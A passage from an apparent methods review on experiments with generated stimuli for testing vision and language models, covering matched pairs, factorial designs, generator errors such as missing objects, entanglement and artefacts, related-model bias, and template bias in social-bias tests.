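With only nine animals, each one affects much of the score. The set has 72 pairs, the same as the number of ordered combinations of two different animals, which suggests one pair per combination. If so, each animal appears in 16 pairs. A network that never recognises a painted lizard would fail all 16 and score at most 56 out of 72, however well it handles arrangement. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP both scored exactly 56. This may be a coincidence, and their errors may be spread over many animals. Separate scores for each animal would show whether they are.

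The set therefore directly supports a conclusion about painted animals. Indirect evidence suggests that the ranking of networks also holds beyond them. Across the 86 networks, the Configural Shape Score correlated at $r = 0.81$ with robustness to noise on photographs of ten kinds of object, compared with 0.62 for the older shape bias. But many of the networks are different sizes of the same design, so the correlation rests on fewer than 86 independent cases. Networks that are stronger overall may also do better on both tests for reasons unrelated to arrangement.

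More styles wouldn't weaken the control, because both images in a pair would still share one style. The obstacle to adding them is that the generator has to satisfy two conflicting prompts with the same patches, and a loose painting style probably makes this easier than a photographic one would.

### Randomising the rest, or varying it on purpose

When matched pairs are too hard to make, an experimenter can randomize the nuisance properties so that they don't correlate with the target property. For each image, a program draws the lighting, distance and camera angle at random, independently of whether the background is grass or sand. On average, the grass and sand images then have the same mix of these properties. This comparison is less precise than one using matched pairs. If the network's confidence has a standard deviation of 0.3 across images, comparing 500 grass images with 500 sand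 images gives a standard error of 0.019, so a real effect of 0.02 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Randomising the prompts doesn't guarantee that the images are random. If the generator draws smaller cows on sand, distance and background become correlated again. Researchers therefore have to check the finished images, for example by comparing the cow's size in the two background groups.

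Another approach keeps the target property constant and varies everything else. Rong, Conwell and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling core, interpretable image properties underlying model-brain similarity with generative models*, used diffusion models to make variations of an image that preserved one kind of information, such as its edges, its background or the meaning of its caption. They compared the activations of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with human brain scans. When the variations preserved the meaning, AlexNet's similarity to a high-level visual area held steady even if the structure changed greatly, but its similarity to early visual areas did not.

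Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, took this approach further, using generated images to test hypotheses about individual neurons. The neurons come from two visual areas of the macaque brain, 438 from the early area V1 and 205 from the later area V4. Each has a "digital twin", a network trained on recordings to predict how the neuron responds to any image. The procedure for one neuron is as follows:

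1. The twin predicts responses to 1.2 million photographs, and the program picks the 15 strongest and the 15 weakest.
2. A language model reads detailed captions of the 15 strongest and writes a hypothesis about what they share, such as a round, glossy, eye-like shape. For neurons with enough baseline activity, it does the same for the weakest.
3. It then writes several different prompts that fit the hypothesis, and a text-to-image model draws them.
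4. The program rotates, scales and shifts each image to suit the neuron, and the twin predicts the response.

If the hypothesis is right, new images that share only the described features should still produce extreme responses. The table gives the proportion of neurons whose response passed the cutoff for the most extreme 5% of responses to ordinary photographs, in the predicted direction.

| Area and direction | Images made from the hypothesis | Random photographs, same adjustments |
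|---|---|---|
| V4, strong response | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, weak response | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, strong response | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, weak response | 56.6% | 23.5% |

These figures count a neuron as a success if its *best* generated image passes. This shows that the description can produce a suitable image, but the typical image would have to pass to show that the feature works in any surroundings. The comparison with random photographs may also be uneven. The best of ten random photographs would reach the top 5% for about 40% of neurons by chance, even without adjustments, so the 8.8% probably comes from a stricter rule.

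The generator's biases can limit such a test. One neuron responded most strongly to eye-like shapes on backgrounds of any colour, but the generated images did not fully reproduce that range of backgrounds. A text-to-image model prompted for an eye will usually draw skin around it, so testing whether the background matters requires prompts that specify eye-like shapes in unusual places. Testing whether the eye-like shape is *necessary* requires another set of images with the same surroundings but no such shape.

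Lad and colleagues point out that they tested the digital twins rather than the animals. They kept only neurons that a twin predicted well, which in V4 were about half of those recorded. The V4 twin, the captioning model and the image generator all learned from data that overlap heavily with ImageNet, the source of the 1.2 million photographs. They may agree less on other kinds of image.

### Factorial designs

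If an experimenter knows which nuisance properties matter most, the set can include every combination of them with the target. This is a *factorial design*, and each varied property is a *factor*. Five factors with two values each, such as near or far, give $2^5 = 32$ combinations. Every image helps estimate the effect of every factor. For distance, for example, 16 of the combinations are near and 16 are far, and the other four factors are balanced across the two groups. Varying one factor at a time from a single starting image would use fewer images, but each effect would apply only to that starting point.

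A full factorial also reveals *interactions*, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Sand might reduce accuracy only when the cow is far away. A factor's *main effect* is its average effect over all values of the other factors.

Each added two-valued factor doubles the number of combinations, so statisticians developed *fractional* designs, which use a chosen part of the full set. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) applies them to generated images and proposes eight runs for five factors. The design writes each factor's two values as −1 and +1, takes all eight combinations of factors A, B and C, and sets D to the product AB and E to the product AC.

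| Run | A | B | C | D = AB | E = AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + |

Using fewer runs can make an interaction between two factors look like the effect of a third. Let A be the background, B the distance and D the lighting. Suppose that lighting has no effect, but the network's error rate is 60% when A and B have the same sign and 40% when they differ. The runs with the same sign are 1, 4, 5 and 8, which are exactly the runs where D is +. The experimenter will therefore see a 20-point effect of lighting that is really an interaction between background and distance, and repeating the eight runs won't reveal the mistake.

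This design is Resolution III, so its main effects are mixed with two-factor interactions. Sarkar incorrectly describes it as a Resolution IV design that keeps the main effects unconfounded. A design's resolution is the length of the shortest product of factors that is constant over all the runs. Because D = AB and E = AC, the products ABD, ACE and BCDE are always +1, and the shortest of these have three letters. No eight-run design for five two-level factors has a higher resolution. With sixteen runs, setting E = ABCD gives Resolution V, which separates main effects from two-factor interactions and two-factor interactions from one another.

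The mistake doesn't affect Sarkar's results, because the experiments did not use the eight-run design. They used balanced sets of 5,000 and 400 images from simple drawing programs. For the larger set, Sarkar trained a classifier to tell squares, ellipses and hearts apart, and planted two flaws in the training data: each shape appeared only in its own third of the picture (left, middle or right), and only 5 of 40 orientations occurred. An audit then tested whether the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, differed between the values of each factor. The $F$ values were 219.7 for shape, 45.9 for orientation, 5.8 for scale, 2.1 for horizontal position and 1.5 for vertical position.

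All five were statistically significant, so the audit flagged both planted flaws. But it also flagged scale and vertical position, which had no planted flaws, and scale had a higher value than the position shortcut. The shortcut's value was probably lower because it is an interaction between shape and horizontal position. A classifier that judged shape entirely by horizontal position would be right about a third of the shapes at every position, so its average error would be the same from left to right. Testing one factor at a time could therefore miss the shortcut, while testing shape and position together would show it clearly. Sarkar acknowledges that strong interactions may need such a test.

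The other audit tested a network that labels the pixels in drawn scenes. The network's training set held five factors constant and varied only the objects' material. The audit flagged four of the five, with the highest $F$ (89.8) for background complexity, but did not flag camera angle. After retraining with a penalty for relying on some of these factors, the $F$ for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. Sarkar interprets this as the network shifting its reliance from one factor to another. But the retrained network was almost perfect, with an average overlap of 0.998 between its labels and the correct ones. Because $F$ is a ratio, even a tiny difference between camera angles can produce a large value when almost no errors remain. The size of the difference would have been more informative.

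Randomising everything repaired the shape classifier at least as well as targeting its diagnosed flaws. Extra training images aimed at those flaws raised its accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%, while two ways of sampling the same number of images from the full range gave 82.4% and 85.1%. A factorial design is useful because it can identify what was wrong, but it requires a generator that can produce every combination of factors. A drawing program can do this, but a text-to-image model may fail to put a cow in a kitchen, or may change the cow when it does. Sarkar leaves tests on diffusion models to later work.

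### Artificial or natural stimuli

Neuroscientists have long disputed whether controlled or natural stimuli are the better tool. Two essays in *Nature Neuroscience* set out the opposing positions in 2005. Rust and Movshon (*In praise of artifice*) agreed that a theory of vision must ultimately predict responses to natural scenes, but they objected to using such scenes to find the theory. A photograph contains thousands of correlated properties that nobody chose, so many wrong theories can fit the responses to it. Rust and Movshon wanted researchers to build models with artificial stimuli and then test them on natural ones.

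Felsen and Dan argued in *A natural approach to studying vision* that measurements with bars and gratings may not predict how visual neurons respond to a natural scene, because the neurons don't simply add up their responses to the parts of an image. They added that nobody can test every possible image, and natural images are the ones the visual system has to handle. Hamilton and Huth (2020) made a similar case for speech in *The revolution will not be controlled*. Isolated words and simple sentences leave out much of what people do when they follow a story, and researchers can use a single natural recording to test many hypotheses. They argued that statistical models can separate the recording's correlated properties afterwards, but this works only for properties that someone has measured and that sometimes occur separately.

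Carvalho and Lampinen (2025) argue in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* that a system that learns in a rich environment may generalise quite differently from one that learns a single simple task. They also argue that a simple task can have many solutions, most of which would fail in the real world, so a model that explains behaviour on that task may have found the wrong one.

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), however, argue in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* that a test counts for little unless a wrong theory would probably fail it. Predicting responses to natural images is often a weak test in this sense, because a network can succeed by using the background. The benefits of variety in training are also no reason to avoid artificial stimuli in testing. A laboratory volunteer has had a lifetime of seeing, and a tested network has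 usually been trained on millions of photographs. Researchers use artificial stimuli only afterwards, to find out which solution that experience produced.

This answer doesn't address Felsen and Dan's objection, since a property that matters in a line drawing may not matter in a street scene. Generated photographs seem to solve this problem, because an experimenter can change one property of a realistic scene. But they can also combine the weaknesses of both kinds of stimulus. Their nuisance properties are as numerous and correlated as those in a real photograph, which is the problem Rust and Movshon raised. They also cover a narrower range than the world does, so Felsen and Dan's objection still applies.

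The dispute was sharper in 2005 because researchers could show an animal only a limited number of images in an hour of recording, and each natural scene left room for one fewer controlled image. Running a network on another 10,000 images takes very little time, so an experimenter can establish an effect on tightly matched pairs and then measure it again on a varied, randomised set. If the effect shrinks or reverses, comparing its size across kinds of scene shows where the first result stops applying.

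## Errors the generator introduces

Suppose an experimenter asks a generator for a picture of a cow on sand, to compare with one of a cow on grass. The new picture may have no cow, or a smaller cow than the one on grass. It may also contain traces of the generation process, such as a faint blur, that affect the tested network. If the generator and the tested network are related, that network may do better or worse on the picture than other networks would, for reasons unrelated to the sand. A picture can pass a test for one of these errors and still have another.

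| Error | What goes wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing property | The stimulus doesn't show what the prompt requested | Check the stimuli and count the failures separately in each condition |
| Entanglement | Another property changes with the target | Measure that property in the finished stimuli and compare conditions |
| Synthesis artefacts | The stimulus carries traces of the generating process | Train a detector to tell real from generated stimuli, separately in each condition |
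| Shared model family | The generator and the tested network have related designs or training data | Repeat the test with an unrelated generator |

### When the requested property is missing

Missing objects do the most harm when they are more common in one condition than in the other. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a network recognises 90% of cows, on grass and on sand alike. The generator leaves the cow out of 2% of the grass images and 12% of the sand images, and the experimenter marks the network wrong on all of these because it doesn't answer "cow". Measured accuracy is then $0.98 \times 0.90 = 88.2\%$ on grass and $0.88 \times 0.90 = 79.2\%$ on sand. The nine-point difference comes entirely from the missing cows, since the network recognises cows equally well on both backgrounds.

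If the experimenter knows the failure rates, dividing 79.2% by 0.88 gives back the true 90%. But this works only if the network is wrong on every image without a cow. A network that treats grass as evidence of a cow may answer "cow" for an empty pasture, and the experimenter would mark it right. With $m$ for the share of images that lack the cow, $a$ for accuracy on the rest, and $g$ for how often the network says "cow" when there isn't one, measured accuracy is

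$$(1-m)\,a + m\,g .$$

Removing the faulty images is safer than correcting for them, because $g$ is usually unknown and can differ between grass and sand.

Images that lack the requested property can also hide a real effect. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) reports that when a prompt said to leave an object out, people could still see it in 87.3% of the images. Suppose removing an object lowers a network's confidence by 0.30. If only 12.7% of the "without" images lack the object, and those images are otherwise like the rest, the measured drop is $0.127 \times 0.30 \approx 0.04$.

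Smaller differences between conditions are easier to overlook. In *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025) examined whether networks that diagnose chest X-rays respond to a patient's race. They trained a diffusion model to produce versions of an X-ray for different self-reported racial groups, and checked the results with a separate classifier. On one dataset, the classifier found the requested group in 93.3% of the images meant to be White, 91.8% of the Asian ones and 88.7% of the Black ones. Either the generator or the classifier fails more often for Black patients. VoiceBBQ's accent check left the same uncertainty about its American voices.

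### Checking with people and with classifiers

Human judgment is the usual standard for a manipulation check, and annotators can check for entanglement at the same time. For *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, annotators compared portraits with versions edited with prompts such as "turn the woman into a man", and judged whether the perceived gender had changed and whether everything else had stayed the same. The paper reports the share of rejected images separately for women and men, and comparing the two would reveal a false gap.

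Annotators can also fail to recognise a property that is there. *Cultural Counterfactuals* (2026) describes images that place a person in a culturally specific setting. After automatic filtering and regeneration, annotators found that the person was missing from 0.3% of the images and the setting was unrecognisable in 4.3%. In another 9.7%, they couldn't identify the culture even in the source picture of the setting, so these cases weren't generator errors, though they would have looked like them without the source pictures.

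A check on a small sample can miss a lot. If an annotator finds no failures in 100 images, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. Larger checks are expensive, so many experimenters use a classifier or a vision-language model, but its errors may also differ between conditions. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026) gives a striking example, in which the generators had to draw objects such as clovers with the right number of parts. By human judgement, Z-Image scored 71.3% and FLUX.2-dev 66.6%. A vision-language model put FLUX.2-dev ahead under all four scoring procedures, by 3.1 to 6.4 points. If these had been two conditions of an experiment, the check would have pointed to the wrong one as the less reliable. (Only one person had labelled the Z-Image pictures, so the human figures are uncertain too.)

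An experimenter can correct for a checker's errors by having people label a sample. Suppose the checker flags a share $c$ of the faulty images and wrongly flags a share $w$ of the good ones. The share it flags overall is $q = cm + w(1-m)$, which gives

$$m = \frac{q-w}{c-w}.$$

With $c = 0.80$ and $w = 0.05$, the checker would flag 6.5% of the grass images and 14.0% of the sand images in the invented example, and the formula recovers the true 2% and 12%. The sample has to include both conditions because $c$ and $w$ may differ between them. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which scores generated images for stereotypes, ratings by the vision-language model Qwen3-VL correlated with human ratings at $r = 0.83$ for images about race but only 0.57 for images about religion. When asked which of two contrasting versions was more stereotyped, Qwen3-VL reversed the human order in 12 of 100 cases and Gemma-4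 in 16.

A checker can also get the overall rate about right while being unreliable on individual images. In the negation experiment, the automatic measure found the unwanted object in 85.3% of images, and people found it in 87.3%. But when people and the measure each sorted the test cases into five outcomes, they agreed on only 42% of them. A measure like this may be good enough to estimate a failure rate, but it is a poor basis for deciding which images to discard.

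### Why filtering can favour the tested network

Throwing away images that a classifier fails to recognise also creates a bias. The classifier rejects images whose cow is hard to recognise as well as images without a cow. If the tested network resembles the classifier, it would often have got these hard images wrong too. Suppose every image does contain a cow and the two networks perform as follows (the numbers are again invented).

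| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Both recognise the cow | 74% | 50% |
| Only the filtering classifier does | 6% | 10% |
| Only the tested network does | 6% | 10% |
| Neither does | 14% | 30% |
| Tested network's accuracy on all images | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Its accuracy on the images the filter keeps | 92.5% | 83.3% |

Filtering raises both scores and shrinks the real gap between them from 20 points to about nine. If the two networks' errors were unrelated, filtering would leave the scores at 80% and 60%.

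Many filters use CLIP to measure how well an image matches a text. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) found that CLIP filtering favours typical examples of a class, whether the images were compared using features from CLIP or from two other networks. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, kept only the 30% of images in each class that best matched the class name according to CLIP, then used them to train a CLIP model further. This is a reasonable way to remove "dog" pictures without a dog from training data, but in a test set for CLIP it would also remove many of the images that CLIP handles badly, which the test is meant to find.

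*What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* (Mundra, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) used a better rule for its benchmark of questions about crowded scenes. Human annotators discarded a question if the answer wasn't clearly visible in the image, but never because the question was hard or someone had answered it wrongly. For matched pairs, it also helps to discard both images when either fails, since otherwise the two conditions would contain different scenes.

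### When another property changes too

Suppose the cow is present in both pictures but comes out smaller on sand. If the change in size is modest, the measured effect of sand is approximately

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} \approx \Delta + \lambda s ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the effect of sand itself, $\lambda$ is the leak (how much the cow's size changes when the background does), and $s$ is the network's sensitivity (how much its output changes per unit of size). This is a simpler version of the earlier split into a target effect and a drift. It makes clear that a leak does no harm if the network ignores the property that leaked.

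For example, sand might lower the network's confidence by 0.02, but the generator might also draw the cow 20% smaller on sand. If confidence falls by 0.003 for each per cent of lost size, the smaller cow adds $20 \times 0.003 = 0.06$ to the drop. The experimenter then measures a drop of 0.08, four times the true effect of sand. If the generator instead drew the cow 20% larger, and confidence rose with size at the same rate, sand would seem to raise confidence by 0.04.

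Both $\lambda$ and $s$ can be measured. An object detector or a human annotator can draw a box around each cow and compare sizes on grass and sand. To estimate the sensitivity, the experimenter can paste the same cow at several sizes onto one background. Subtracting $\lambda s$ then gives a rough estimate of $\Delta$. It is rough because the network may be more sensitive to size on sand than on grass. If there are several leaks, each adds its own term, and any unmeasured leaks remain in the result.

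Sarkar tested whether the audit that had found planted flaws in networks would also reveal such a leak. A small drawing program made 64-by-64-pixel pictures of coloured shapes, varying their shape, colour, size, style and position. These five properties were independent in one version of the program. In the other, style also affected size, with a rough style enlarging the shape by 30% and a sketchy one shrinking it by 21%. The table gives the audit's $F$ value for each property.

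| Property | $F$, independent | $F$, style also changes size |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| Colour | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Size | 11.4 | 3.6 |
| Style | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| Position | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The value for style tripled, as the formula predicts when a network is sensitive to size and changing the style also changes the size somewhat. The value for size fell, probably because the recorded sizes no longer matched the drawn ones. A factorial design can't prevent this, because it balances the sizes the experimenter requests, while style alters the sizes the program draws.

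Sarkar concludes that the audit can detect entanglement, but the table only weakly supports this. The value for shape fell by 4.1, almost as much as the value for style rose, although nothing had leaked into or out of shape. The conclusion also depends on comparing the two columns. An experimenter using a diffusion model has no perfectly independent version of it, so they would have only the right-hand column, where style looks like a property the network responds to. Measuring the drawn shapes would have exposed the leak immediately. Like Sarkar's other audits, this one used a drawing program, whose properties are easier to separate than a diffusion model's.

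### Synthesis artefacts

A generated image can show the requested cow at the requested size and still differ from a photograph in unintended ways. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) scored real and generated images on photographic qualities and found limited overlap between the two groups' scores on some qualities, including sharpness and noisiness. A network might respond to these differences, called artefacts, instead of to the target property.

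Ma and colleagues checked their generated X-rays for artefacts by training a network to distinguish them from real ones. For each combination of original and requested racial group, they took 2,500 real and 2,500 generated X-rays, all from healthy patients. They trained a ResNet-101, a convolutional network, on 80% of the images and used 10% for the final test. They measured its performance by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen generated image a higher "generated" score than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing, so they counted a value near 0.5 as a pass.

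The AUC was 0.51 or 0.52 when the generator reproduced an X-ray without changing the group, and between 0.54 and 0.58 when it converted the X-ray to another group. The final test had about 250 images of each kind, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.026. The highest value is therefore three standard errors above chance, and all six conversions were above chance. Ma and colleagues attribute this to leftover features of the original group rather than to artefacts. In either case, the converted images contain something that the unconverted copies lack, and a diagnostic network could respond to it.

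The detector could at least find subtle patterns. The same type of network, trained on as many real X-rays, told racial groups apart with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, which people can't do by eye. A more direct control would be to add a faint, known artefact to some real images and see whether the detector finds it.

Even a capable detector can miss artefacts. The artefacts may be rare. If 3% of the generated images had an obvious fault and the rest were perfect, the AUC would be $0.03 \times 1 + 0.97 \times 0.5 = 0.515$, the same as the values Ma and colleagues took as a pass. The detector may also be less sensitive to artefacts than the tested network, which has a different design and different training. And since this detector was given only X-rays of healthy patients, its failure can't rule out artefacts in X-rays that show disease. Ma and colleagues warn that the generator might introduce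 an anatomical artefact that a diagnostic network mistakes for a disease.

A successful detector doesn't prove the experiment invalid, because what it detects may not affect the tested network. Prabhu and colleagues' unedited reconstructions are more direct evidence of whether the network is affected, and they barely changed accuracy.

### When artefacts cancel out

If both images in a matched pair have the same artefact, subtracting one output from the other removes its effect only if the artefact changes both outputs by the same amount. Whether it does depends partly on the scale used for the output. Classifiers usually convert an internal score $z$ into a probability, which for two possible answers is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose a cow scores 3 on grass and 1 on sand, and a blur lowers both scores by 3. The difference between the scores stays at 2, but the difference between the probabilities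 rises from about 0.22 to 0.38.

| | Score on grass | Score on sand | Difference in score | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the blur | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.95 − 0.73 = 0.22 |
| With the blur | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0.50 − 0.12 = 0.38 |

The blur cancels in the score but makes the effect of sand on the probability look much larger. It can also make an effect look smaller if it pushes both probabilities close to zero. If the blur erases the target property, it doesn't cancel on any scale. For example, two blurred pictures can't show whether a network uses fine texture, however well they match.

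An artefact also fails to cancel when only one image has it, as when an experimenter compares an original photograph with a version edited by the generator. ImageCFGen, one of the methods in Ma and colleagues' comparisons, avoids this by comparing the edited image with a reconstruction of the original, so that the generator has produced both. But the conversions in their own experiment were easier to detect than the plain copies, which suggests that editing leaves traces beyond those of reconstruction. Training one detector on the grass images and another on the sand images would show whether the artefacts differ with the background. AUCs of 0.60 and 0.80, for example, would mean that they do and won't cancel.

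Speech has the same problem. Two clips from one text-to-speech system share its usual artefacts, but comparing a human recording with its clone confounds the change in the speaker's voice with the effects of synthesis.

### Generators related to the tested network

Developers often train image generators and vision-language models on similar data, and a single model may both generate and interpret images. A network might then do better on images from a related generator, because they show objects much as its training data did. It might also do worse, if the network and the generator learned the same mistake about how objects look.

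Mundra and colleagues checked whether a model that generated some of the images in their benchmark, MIMO-Bench, had an advantage on those images. Each question identifies one object among many similar ones, such as "the plant whose pot is vertically striped with yellow and white", and most questions are about a property of that object. The real photographs are mostly of outdoor scenes, so the team added indoor scenes generated with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a small pilot on the generated images, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 47.7% of the property questions correctly, compared with 49.7% for GPT-5, 47.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 45.1% for InternVL3.5. The team concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no clear advantage on its own images.

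Scores on the generated images alone can't show whether a network has an advantage on them, because an advantage could raise a weak network's score to the level of the others. The change in score from real photographs to generated images is more informative, and readers can calculate it from the main results.

| Property questions answered correctly | Real photographs | Generated images | Change |
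|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 47.2% | −1.9 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 52.8% | 49.8% | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.7% | 47.0% | −0.7 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 47.6% | 43.3% | −4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.6% | 50.6% | +12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.5% | 71.8% | +25.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.5% | 73.0% | +27.5 |
| People | 89.3% | 85.7% | −3.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.9 points, and the other three networks from the pilot lost 2.7 on average, which supports the team's conclusion. The two newer Gemini models, however, were about average on real photographs but far ahead of every other network on the generated images. Mundra and colleagues tried other sets of answer options, shuffled the options and deliberately biased them, but the scores never moved by more than 3 points. They call the gap an anomaly and do not explain it. They also point out that neither of the newer models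 made the images, so running the pilot on them would test whether a model does better on images from its own family, not whether it does better on images it made itself.

The newer models may have a family advantage if they learned from images that earlier Gemini systems produced. The counting questions in the same benchmark are some evidence against this. On those, the two newer models scored 7.3 and 14.4 points higher on generated images than on real ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 18.8 and Qwen3-VL-32B gained 14.7. If the newer models found Gemini's images easier to see in general, their counting gains should also have been unusually large. The generated images also differ from the photographs in content, so the newer models may instead be unusually good with plant pots, cushions and other indoor objects. Testing the models on photographs of similar rooms, or on images from an unrelated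 generator given the same prompts, would help separate these explanations.

It is also unclear which model drew the pictures. Mundra and colleagues name Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the same series includes a separate image generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. If that model drew them, even the pilot tested a related model rather than the generator itself.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) includes a similar check on images altered to contradict what people usually see. GPT-4.1 gave the usual answer 88.73% of the time on images made by GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so every time on images made by Gemini 2.0 Flash. With rates this high, neither model could have had much of an advantage on images from its own family, but either could have had a disadvantage.

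The model that performs the manipulation check can also come from the same family as the generator or the tested network. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), vision-language models rated image captions, and every model tested was biased towards its own. Qwen-based judges were also biased towards the captions of other Qwen-based models in nine of 12 pairings. The same may not hold for judging images, but these results are a good reason to choose a checker from a different family than the generator and the tested network.

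Repeating at least part of an experiment with a second generator is the most practical protection. *VIGNETTE* (2025), a test of social bias, used images from FLUX, then repeated one of its evaluations on five networks with images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and found broadly the same patterns. *VLBiasBench* (2024) also found that the rankings of networks barely changed after switching to newer generators. A stable ranking is weaker evidence than a stable effect, though, because an artefact that lowers every network's score by ten points doesn't change the ranking. Two generators can also introduce the same error, especially if they were trained on similar web images, so agreement between them is most convincing when they differ in the property that might have leaked. If one generator draws smaller cows on sand and another draws larger ones, but the network's confidence falls by the same amount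 with both, the cow's size is unlikely to be the cause.

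## Template bias

Results from two generators can agree and still be misleading if both generators receive the same prompt wording. For example, every prompt in an experiment might read "a photo of a cow on grass" or "a photo of a cow on sand". The fixed wording is a *template*, into which the experimenter inserts the varied element. An image layout or the unchanging part of a spoken sentence can also be a template. *Template bias* is a measured effect that changes when the experimenter replaces the shared template with an equivalent one, such as "a photograph showing sand with a cow standing on it".

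A template that lowers the network's confidence equally on grass and sand does no harm, because the loss cancels within each matched pair. The trouble starts when the wording changes the *difference* between grass and sand, so template bias is an interaction between the template and the target property. Let $\Delta$ be the average effect over all the templates that the conclusion should cover. The difference within pair $i$ of template $j$ is then

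$$d_{ij} = \Delta + b_j + e_{ij},$$

where $b_j$ is the template's own contribution and $e_{ij}$ is the variation between pairs that share the template. More pairs from template $j$, with new objects, names or seeds as fillers, average out $e_{ij}$ but leave $b_j$ in the result.

In this invented example, an experimenter uses 1,000 pairs for each of three templates to measure the difference, in percentage points, between a network's accuracy on grass and its accuracy on sand.

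| Template | Measured effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | +8 | +5.5 to +10.5 |
| B | +6 | +3.5 to +8.5 |
| C | −5 | −7.5 to −2.5 |

The mean effect is +3. Template A alone would give almost three times the mean, B alone would give twice the mean, and C alone would give an effect in the opposite direction. All three results are statistically significant, and testing 10,000 pairs per template would only make them look more secure.

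The mean of +3 points describes these three wordings well, but it is also a very imprecise estimate for wordings in general. If the three are a sample from all suitable wordings, their standard deviation of 7 points gives a standard error of 4.0 points. With so few templates, the 95% interval runs from about −14 to +20.

### Rewording tests of social bias

The best-known evidence comes from tests of social bias in language models. Researchers often insert words such as "he" and "she" into fixed sentences, which yields thousands of items from a handful of templates. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) wrote 90 rewordings of 14 such templates from four tasks. They changed the tense, switched between active and passive, altered punctuation, swapped in synonyms or added a harmless phrase. A small group of specialists voted on which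 rewordings to keep. The network tested in every task was a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. With the rewordings, the bias measure ranged from 81% lower to 162% higher than with the original templates, depending on the task.

The 162% comes from a fill-in-the-blank task. The original template is "X is [character trait]", and the network predicts the hidden word X. Each trait's score shows whether the trait favours a male or a female word, after correcting for the network's general preference between them. The table gives the share of traits that favour the male word, so 50% means an even split.

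| Wording | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
| X is … (original) | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| X was … | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| X can be described as … | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| X tends to be …, X is prone to being … (average of the two) | 68.7% | 73.7% |

The last row is calculated from the published average of all four rewordings. The network seems to link almost four in five traits with women when the wording uses "is", but it links at least two in three with men when the wording uses "was".

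The average for negative traits over the four rewordings is 55.3%, which is 162% more than 21.1%. Seshadri and colleagues describe this as an increase in the bias measurement, but 55% is much closer to an even split than 21% is. The 81% reduction comes from a task in which the network judges whether one sentence implies another, such as "an accountant bought a car" and "a woman bought a car". The gender difference there both shrank and changed sign, from −0.037 to +0.007. On a related measure, putting the sentences in the passive moved the difference from −0.114 to +0.175. The percentages therefore summarize the results poorly, though the reversals are real.

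The results for sentiment analysis were milder. Of 40 rewordings, 13 changed whether the result was statistically significant, but only one reversed the direction of the effect. A small shift across the significance threshold is enough to change whether a result counts as significant.

Researchers can disagree about whether two templates are equivalent. Seshadri and colleagues tried to preserve the meaning, but they state that their rewordings need not be strict paraphrases. "X is prone to being cruel" doesn't mean quite the same as "X is cruel", and a network that responds to the difference isn't necessarily unreliable. The change in its output counts as template bias only if the experimenter wanted a conclusion that covers both wordings.

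### What later work found

*Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2024) compared nine prompt formats on BBQ, the written test behind VoiceBBQ. The formats differed only in the task instruction and in whether the answer options were labelled with upper-case or lower-case letters. One model's bias score, on a scale from −100 to 100, varied by 34 points across the formats. But most of the 12 models were close to guessing among the three options even when the prompt included worked examples, and almost any change to the prompt can alter a model's answers when it is guessing.

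Some of the apparent sensitivity to templates comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, ran seven models on 12 templates written by GPT-4o. Gemma-2's accuracy on one set of science questions had a standard deviation across templates of 0.28 when a program compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but 0.005 when another language model judged the full answers. Rigid scoring had marked correct answers wrong because they came in an unexpected form.

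These results are for average accuracy, however, which can stay stable while individual answers change. Human annotators checked a sample of the answers and found that 27% of questions were answered correctly under some of the 12 templates and incorrectly under others. A matched pair compares individual answers, so these changes can affect its result.

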